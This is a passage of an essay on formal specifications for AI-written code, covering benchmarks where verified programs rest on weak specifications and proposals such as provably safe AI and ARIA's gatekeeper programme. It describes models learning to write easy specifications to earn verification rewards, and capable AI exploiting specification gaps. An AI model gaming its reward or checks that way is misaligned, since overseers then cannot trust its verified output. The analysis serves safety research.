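This comparison sets no upper limit on how strong a specification can be. If a search program happens to return the first position of a value, a specification that guarantees the first position is stronger than one that guarantees any position, and would earn the reward. The programmer may never have wanted to guarantee this, and doing so would prevent a later, faster version from returning a different position. The references are also only a rough guide to anyone's intention, because a language model wrote them.

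ATLAS freezes the specification before the model writes any code, which only prevents later changes. If the same model wrote the specification and the reward depends only on verification, the model can learn to write specifications that are easy to satisfy. To remove that incentive, someone else has to write the specification, or a separate check has to score it. The model can then exploit only the gaps that the author or the check missed.

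### How often verified code misses the requirement

Models also write weak specifications when no such reward encourages them to. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, September 2026) presents 400 problems, 100 each in C, Java, Rust and Python. A model reads the English requirement and the function's signature, writes a specification, and then writes code to meet it. It cannot change the specification while writing or repairing the code.

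People listed the obligations each specification should contain, such as a condition on the result or a requirement that some data stay unchanged. The model never sees this list. An automatic solver, not an LLM judge, checks whether the specification logically covers each item. A problem counts as a joint success only if the code verifies and the specification covers the whole list.

Across four models that got no chance to repair their code, 71.0% of the programs verified but only 44.1% were joint successes. So nearly two in five verified programs had a specification that missed at least one obligation. One Python function, for instance, should return x if a flag is true and y if it is false. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote this postcondition:

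```
Ensures(Implies(flag, Result() == x))
```

A function that always returned x would have met it.

More effort on the code helped little. Letting DeepSeek V3.2 repair its C programs using the verifier's error messages raised the number that verified from 34 to 60, but joint successes rose only from 8 to 11. Asking models to list the requirements before formalizing them improved coverage, but sometimes made the proofs too hard. With Kimi-K2.7-Code on the Rust problems, verified programs fell from 91 to 60 and joint successes from 57 to 43. Using both methods, the four models averaged 49.1%, and Claude Sonnet 5 did best with 65.5%.

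Even these joint success rates may be too high. Under the published formula, a specification gets credit for an intended precondition if some of its clauses are no stricter than that precondition, so adding a clause that excluded most valid inputs wouldn't lower its score. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that coverage doesn't rule out specifications that are too restrictive.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, November 2026) reports a much larger gap. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 to rerun a method published in 2025 by Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula, in which a model writes Dafny code that a compiler turns into Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs from ten attempts at each of 164 simple problems, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For those programs, Dafny checked properties such as termination but had no requirement to check the results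 against.

Vempaty and colleagues emphasize an even lower figure, that only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a definition in the separate specification file. This test checks only names, so it rejects a good postcondition written out in full and accepts a reference to a definition that is always true. The original method also relied on ordinary tests rather than postconditions, and 92.6% of the new attempts passed the benchmark's basic tests. The result is therefore mainly evidence against using Dafny's acceptance rate as a measure of correctness.

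Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires at least one postcondition of each method to refer to a definition in the specification file. On one benchmark, 124 of the system's 1,080 fully verified Rust programs (11.5%) still failed hidden tests, as did 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) on part of VeriContest. Weak specifications could explain these failures, but so could errors in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust. VeriContest also checks specifications directly. Of the 1,316 VeriContest programs that verified and passed the tests, only 535 (40.7%) had a specification that passed these checks.

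### Testing a specification with right and wrong answers

Vempaty and colleagues used VeriContest's check on postconditions here, which turns the postcondition into a small program that takes an input and an output and returns true or false. The program should return true for correct outputs and false for wrong ones. If the task is to find the largest number in a list, but the postcondition requires only that the result be at least 0, the program would return true for the input [5, 3, 7] and the output 0, even though the correct output is 7.

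The wrong outputs must be close enough to the right ones to expose a missing requirement. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 189 Lean programming tasks, creates them by altering right outputs. One task is to remove the element at a given position. Counting from zero, removing position 2 from [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] should give [1, 2, 4, 5].

| Wrong output | Requirement it breaks |
|---|---|
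| [1, 2, 4] | The list gets shorter by exactly one |
| [2, 2, 4, 5] | Elements before the position stay the same |
| [1, 2, 4, 4] | Elements after the position move one place to the left |

A specification without the middle requirement would accept [2, 2, 4, 5]. Half the tasks have at least 12 such negative tests. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 wrote specifications that the benchmark scored as sound and complete for 52.3% of the tasks and correct code for 72.6%.

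Some postconditions, such as those that refer to every integer, can't run as programs. Faria and colleagues instead had Dafny prove each test's expected result from the specification. They also compared the models' final specifications with expert ones by hand and found that 106 of 110 were logically equivalent. In three of the others, the precondition was weaker than the English description required, for instance because it allowed an empty array. The fourth required the program to return the first position of a value, although the description allowed any position.

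The ordinary tests had missed all four faults. Faria and colleagues caught them by testing claims that Dafny should not be able to prove. For example, a search for 3 in [3, 2, 1, 3] may return index 0 or 3, so if Dafny can prove that the result is 0, the specification wrongly rules out 3. Claude Opus 4.5 then corrected all four specifications.

Mutation, which changes the program instead of the output, is another way to look for gaps. If a tool makes the sorting program drop the last element of its output, the result still verifies against the specification that only requires order, but not against the one that also requires a rearrangement. A mutated program that still verifies is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't always mean that the specification is weak. Suppose a sorting program merges two sorted halves and takes equal items from the left half first. Changing one `<=` to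 `<` makes it take them from the right half first. The output is the same for integers, but the sort is no longer stable, so customer orders that compare as equal may not keep their original order, and someone has to decide whether that matters.

A mutated program may fail to verify because the specification rules it out, or only because the mutation broke a proof hint. Directly testing outputs avoids this ambiguity.

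### Comparing independent descriptions

Tests cover only the cases that someone thought of, but comparing the specification with a second one can cover all inputs, if a prover can settle the comparison. Yan and colleagues suggest writing the second specification from the English request alone. If the two disagree, at least one is wrong or the request is ambiguous. Agreement is weaker evidence, since the models that wrote them may have made the same mistake.

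The procedure in *Clover* (2023) compares three descriptions of a program: the code, its formal annotations and an English comment. Dafny checks that the code meets the annotations. For the other comparisons, GPT-4 reconstructs one description from another, and the procedure compares the result with the original, using formal tools for annotations, runs on sample inputs for code, and a language model for English text.

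For the sorting method that returns an empty list, GPT-4 would probably turn the comment "sorts a list" into annotations that require the output to be a rearrangement of the input. The formal comparison would then show that the original annotations lack this requirement. Generating code from the weak annotations is a less reliable test, because a model given only "the output is in order" may still write an ordinary sorting program. If the original code also sorts correctly, the two programs agree and the weak specification passes.

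*CLEVER* (2025) requires a proof instead. For each of 161 programming problems, a model writes a Lean specification and must prove it equivalent to a hidden reference. It then writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference, not the model's own specification, so a weak specification can't make the programming task easier. In the original tests, the best systems completed only one of the 161 problems.

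The method depends on good references, and many of these were faulty. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) gave the problems to agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. When an agent couldn't prove two specifications equivalent, it had to explain whether its own version was wrong, the reference was wrong, or both were reasonable readings of the English. This audit found that 80 of the 161 references were arguably wrong, and the benchmark's creators accepted all of these findings. People had written the references, so human authorship doesn't guarantee a good specification. Automated tests by another group had flagged only 18 of the problems.

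Equivalence to a reference would also have been a poor reward. Over several runs, Claude wrote at least one specification that the audit considered valid for 159 problems, but it could prove equivalence for only 67. Of the 80 problems with sound references, it wrote a valid specification for 78 and proved equivalence for 65. Some of the remaining failures came from ambiguous English. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to write specifications for up to four different readings of each of the 105 problems it hadn't yet matched. Only 15 of the 290 specifications were provably equivalent to the reference.

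Bad specifications can also pass the proof requirement. Two specifications that no program can meet count as equivalent, just as two false theorems do, even if one is about sorting and the other about searching.

*VERINA* also compares new specifications with references, but it falls back on tests when its prover can't settle the comparison. According to Sosso and colleagues, the prover rarely succeeds, so most of the benchmark's specification scores come from tests.

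The audit suggests that reviewers of a training set could use proof attempts and tests to find disagreements between specifications, and spend their own time deciding which specification is right.

### Why requirements differ from theorems

A theorem's author usually meant something fairly definite, but a software requirement may involve questions that nobody has decided yet. In one of Qian and colleagues' C problems, a function adds the number at location b to the number at location a. A more detailed specification, written by Claude Sonnet 5, also required that the number at b not change. That requirement fails if a and b are the same location, because the addition then changes the number at b too.

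The verifier had accepted the code without the new guarantee, but it couldn't prove the code met that guarantee. Someone has to decide whether to forbid callers from passing the same location twice or to drop the guarantee. Either choice gives a reasonable function, and reading the English description more carefully wouldn't determine which to pick.

A prover can refute many mistranslated theorems, but a specification is neither true nor false on its own. For example, a sorting specification that requires only that the output be in order is consistent, but a program can meet it by always returning an empty list, which is not what the programmer wanted.

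Programmers can judge examples without reading any formal language. If two candidate specifications for sorting customer orders by date differ on stability, a tool could show two orders from the same day and ask whether they have to stay in their original sequence. Answering takes seconds, while checking a formal specification may take several minutes. But the tool can only ask about differences between its candidates, so if none of them limits running time, it won't ask how long the program may take.

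## Formal specifications in AI safety proposals

Some researchers want to use formal specifications to limit what powerful AI systems can do. An AI system would have to prove that its code or planned action is safe, and a small trusted checker would block anything without a valid proof. People wouldn't have to trust or understand the AI system, but they would have to trust the definition of "safe".

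### Provably safe systems

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose that advanced AI should run only as proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets certain specifications. Producing it would take four steps:

1. Neural networks discover useful knowledge and algorithms.
2. People write the specification, with AI helping them to notice what they have left out.
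3. AI systems turn the algorithms into ordinary code, since neural networks themselves are too messy to verify.
4. AI systems prove that the code meets the specification.

Secure hardware would run code only if it came with such a proof. Similar checks would control drones, DNA synthesis machines and the factories that make AI chips.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that only mathematical proof can guarantee control over AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful enough adversary may find.

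The theorem applies only after someone has formally described both the system and the property. It doesn't guarantee that a proof will be short enough to find, and it doesn't cover attacks that exploit something missing from the description, such as interference with the chip. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that a requirement like "don't drive humanity extinct" is hard to specify, and suggest starting with easier ones.

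### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of proposals. Tegmark, Omohundro and Szegedy are among the co-authors. Each proposal in the family has three parts, which would look roughly like this for a self-driving car:

| Part | Purpose | For a self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicts the effects of what the AI system does | The car's other components, road users, road layout and weather |
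| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | A ranked set of driving rules |
| Verifier | Shows how far the system meets the specification, according to the world model | A proof, or an upper limit on the probability of breaking a rule |

The car would also monitor whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and hand over to a simpler backup system if they don't.

The guarantee is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that provably meets its specification for n steps should meet it in reality with probability at least

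(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Over 1,000 steps, this is 99.9% if ε is one in a million but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand, although the proof is valid in both cases.

### ARIA's change of direction

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which is due to end in late 2027. ARIA originally planned to demonstrate AI with mathematical safety guarantees in areas such as energy grids. It hoped this would build support for deploying powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks what the AI does.

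In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then director of the Safeguarded AI programme, explained that he had stopped a call for teams to develop specialized AI because general models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary skills. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for this work to an open-source toolkit for writing and checking specifications, models and proofs.

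Ammann, the programme's new director, adds in the May 2026 programme thesis *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

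A verified firewall would be useful, but it wouldn't control a powerful AI system in general. The change moves the programme towards properties that people already know how to specify. Ammann expects that as AI takes over more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. The programme also funds tools for writing and auditing them.

### Which safety properties people can specify

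These five properties run from the easiest to specify to the hardest:

| Property | What someone has to formalize | Who would check it | State today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | The programming language's rules for using memory | Language experts, once for all programs | Well understood |
| Functional correctness of a component | The right result for every allowed input | The component's designers and users | Good for compression or cryptography, poor where requirements are vague |
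| Access rules | Accounts, credentials and every way into the system | The system's owner and security specialists | Good within the modelled system |
| Limits on a physical system | The limits, the machine's motion and sensors, and its surroundings | Engineers, by comparing the model with measurements | Possible for restricted conditions |
| "Causes no harm" | Harm, causation, and the relevant parts of the world, including people | Nobody has clear authority | Only rough substitutes |

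A memory-safe program reads and writes only the memory it is allowed to use. This rule doesn't depend on the program's purpose, so experts can review one definition carefully and reuse it. But a memory-safe program can still send its users' passwords to an attacker.

An existing program can sometimes serve as the specification for a component's correctness. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI system that translates C code into Rust and proves that the two versions do the same thing. The Rust version would have to keep the C version's mistakes unless someone lists the exceptions, as with other specifications taken from existing code.

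Tegmark and Omohundro call it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. A first attempt might be:

```
∀ s, Opened s → ∃ c, Presented s c ∧ Valid c
```

This means that whenever the computer opens a session s, someone has presented a valid credential c. However, the credential need not belong to the right account, so Alice could open Bob's account with her own password. Replacing `Valid c` with `ValidFor c (account s)` fixes this, but the specification still allows a thief to log in with Bob's password, or an attacker to run code through a flaw in the web server without opening a session. Although the formula is short, reviewers need to know every way into the system to check it.

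For a physical system, even a simple limit requires a model of how the machine moves. Suppose that a drone must never cross a fence. If it flies towards the fence at speed v, reacts after a delay τ and then slows down at a rate a, it needs a distance of

vτ + v²/(2a)

to stop. At 20 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, this is 50 metres. Software that always starts braking 50 metres from the fence is then provably safe in the model. If a tailwind reduces the deceleration to 4, the drone needs 60 metres and ends up 10 metres past the fence. Engineers can assume the worst wind in which they allow the drone to fly, but someone has to measure its effect and keep the drone on the ground in stronger winds.

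"Causes no harm" is much harder. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, so the world model would need to be very detailed. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but that would require a reliable way to find out what it believes.

Ammann mentions another approach, which limits the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. In symbols, this could be

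P(harm if the system acts) − P(harm if it does nothing) ≤ δ.

This specification allows for some unavoidable risk, but it leaves "harm" undefined, and someone has to choose δ. A medical system that never recommended treatment would also meet it. Choosing an acceptable risk is partly a political decision, and Ammann wants the people it affects to take part.

Dalrymple and colleagues also describe specifications that are formal overall but use a neural network to recognize concepts such as injury. This avoids defining those concepts by hand, but the guarantee depends on the network's classifications, much as a translator's reward can depend on an LLM judge.

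### Objections and replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they didn't prove that the landing would succeed. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

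Martinez Suñe replied in a comment on Dickson's post that guaranteed safe AI doesn't require a failure rate of zero, because a specification can include probabilities of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that using a world model only moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the model is accurate enough. He would rather spend the time studying the threats directly.

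Explicit assumptions help reviewers, who can test or reject each one separately. However, an upper limit calculated from an uncertain model is an estimate. It may be a good estimate, like those in other branches of engineering, but it doesn't justify Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that even a superintelligent system couldn't get around the proof.

Dickson's best example is DNA synthesis. He argues that predicting what a new virus would do to people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, an advanced simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require detailed data about it, and a project at Google had taken years to map a millionth of one brain.

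Dalrymple and colleagues suggest the much easier goal of a machine that provably can't make certain known pathogens. A biosafety board could go further and list the sequences the machine is allowed to make. Both versions replace a prediction about biology with something closer to an access rule. A list of forbidden sequences would miss new pathogens, and allowing only listed sequences would delay new research. But the same paper also proposes an AI system that would verify, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit, and Dickson's objection applies in full to that proposal.

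Human behavior raises a similar problem. Dalrymple and colleagues would let the world model include a set of possible reactions for each person, and require the verifier to cover all of them. In the comments on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one commenter asked how anyone could do this for a system able to exploit human psychology. Hardly any message will pass verification if the model includes people who might react to any message by hurting someone, but someone has to justify leaving those people out. Another commenter thought much of the plan unrealistic but still saw value in using AI to secure software.

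Dalrymple and colleagues answer doubts about world models more generally, arguing that an AI system that could threaten humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such systems are possible, accurate world models should be possible too. This doesn't quite follow, because a guarantee needs a model that is accurate enough for every plan the system might choose, while the system itself only needs one that is accurate enough for the plan it has chosen. People also have to be able to inspect the model behind a guarantee.

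Critics also doubt that anyone can verify modern AI itself. According to Hatfield-Dodds, even a small model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. The proposals avoid this problem by verifying either ordinary code that replaces the neural network or the outputs of an unverified network. Hatfield-Dodds answers that ordinary code won't match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Checking outputs avoids that shortcoming, but it works only for tasks where someone can specify what a safe output is.

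Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but not with modelling and specification until it was too late to matter. The prediction about proofs has held up well, since AI systems now prove in hours what used to take experts months. The prediction about modelling and specification is harder to judge, because AI systems also write better specifications than they did in 2024, but the progress described in earlier sections concerns software, not models of biology or society.

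A correct proof is useful only if the machine in use matches the one the proof describes. A buyer can't easily tell whether the circuits in a DNA synthesizer match the design in the proof, and a chatbot's user has no access to the computer that runs it. Dickson therefore expects such proofs to require constant physical inspection. Tegmark and Omohundro propose tamper-resistant hardware that erases its cryptographic keys if someone interferes with it. Ammann lists the difficulty of matching machines to proofs among the open problems of ARIA's programme.

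### Why safety leaves less room for error

A prover can learn from a mistranslated theorem because the proof is still correct mathematics. A proof that a computer follows the faulty login rule is also correct, but it certifies the wrong property. The owner may then rely on the certificate and drop other precautions, such as watching for unusual logins.

Ordinary use might never reveal the mistake, since few people try their own password on someone else's account, but an attacker would try it deliberately. A capable AI system could also exploit such a mistake without malice if it searches for the most effective plan that meets its specification, because that plan may be one the specification should have ruled out. Dalrymple and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once someone treats it as a target. They conclude that specifications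 for strong planners may have to be highly accurate.

The risk of an unfaithful specification also grows with the number of specifications. Suppose that a system's safety depends on 50 specifications and that each independently has a 1% chance of being unfaithful. The chance that all 50 are faithful is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Raising it to 95% would require reducing the error rate to about 0.1% per specification. In a prover's training set, by contrast, a 1% error rate would spoil at most one exercise in a hundred.

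Expert review may be feasible for safety proposals, because experts can spend days on each of 50 specifications but not on each of a million training problems. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest having AI look for cases where two candidate specifications differ. For a login rule, such a case could show reviewers that one version lets Alice into Bob's account.

### Whether the tools mainly improve safety or capability

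Better translators, provers and checkers could make AI-written code more trustworthy, but AI companies could also use them to train more capable models. This makes it unclear whether funding these tools should count as safety work.

The argument for funding this work starts from the amount of code that AI now writes. Ammann cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line set of bioinformatics tools, which would have taken people an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. People can't review code at that speed, and AI is also getting better at attacking it.

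Some evidence suggests that verification helps against attacks. In HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, verified components such as the seL4 operating system kernel withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Making proofs easier to produce could extend this protection to more software. Verified infrastructure would also give some protection against AI systems built without safety measures.

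The plan in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* for building the verifier follows Szegedy's 2020 proposal and closely resembles the training loop for provers. Dalrymple and colleagues thought this would be fairly safe, because the system would be given only mathematics and computer science and would act only through a theorem prover. In practice, systems have not been limited to those subjects. The agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, ran on Claude, a general model trained on far more than mathematics.

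ARIA expects AI companies to benefit from its toolkit. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple said that these companies were eager for difficult new training tasks. He said verifying a firewall could be one, with a reward that is harder to cheat than ordinary tests. He called this a "win-win", since models that are better at proofs would make the toolkit more useful. But the same models might also be better at finding weaknesses in other people's software, a possibility the interview doesn't discuss.

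ARIA's toolkit may add little to AI capability. Dalrymple stopped the call for specialized AI because he expected companies to develop many of the same skills without public money. Companies also have other ways to improve reasoning, since models trained with English-language graders have reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad. The interview shows that ARIA hopes companies will train on its tools, but it includes no measurements of how much this would improve their models.

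If companies will build good translators and provers anyway, public funding for that work adds little to safety. There is a better case for funding verified versions of infrastructure that many organizations share, and tools that help people audit specifications. Companies have less reason to pay for infrastructure that mostly benefits others, and reviewers are already in short supply.

Hatfield-Dodds supports building verified software with AI, but he doesn't consider it a substitute for making general AI systems safe. Some advocates hope to rely on AI tools that only answer requests, instead of agents that pursue goals. He points out that anyone can turn such a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer. Verifying the tool's code would not show whether those actions were safe.
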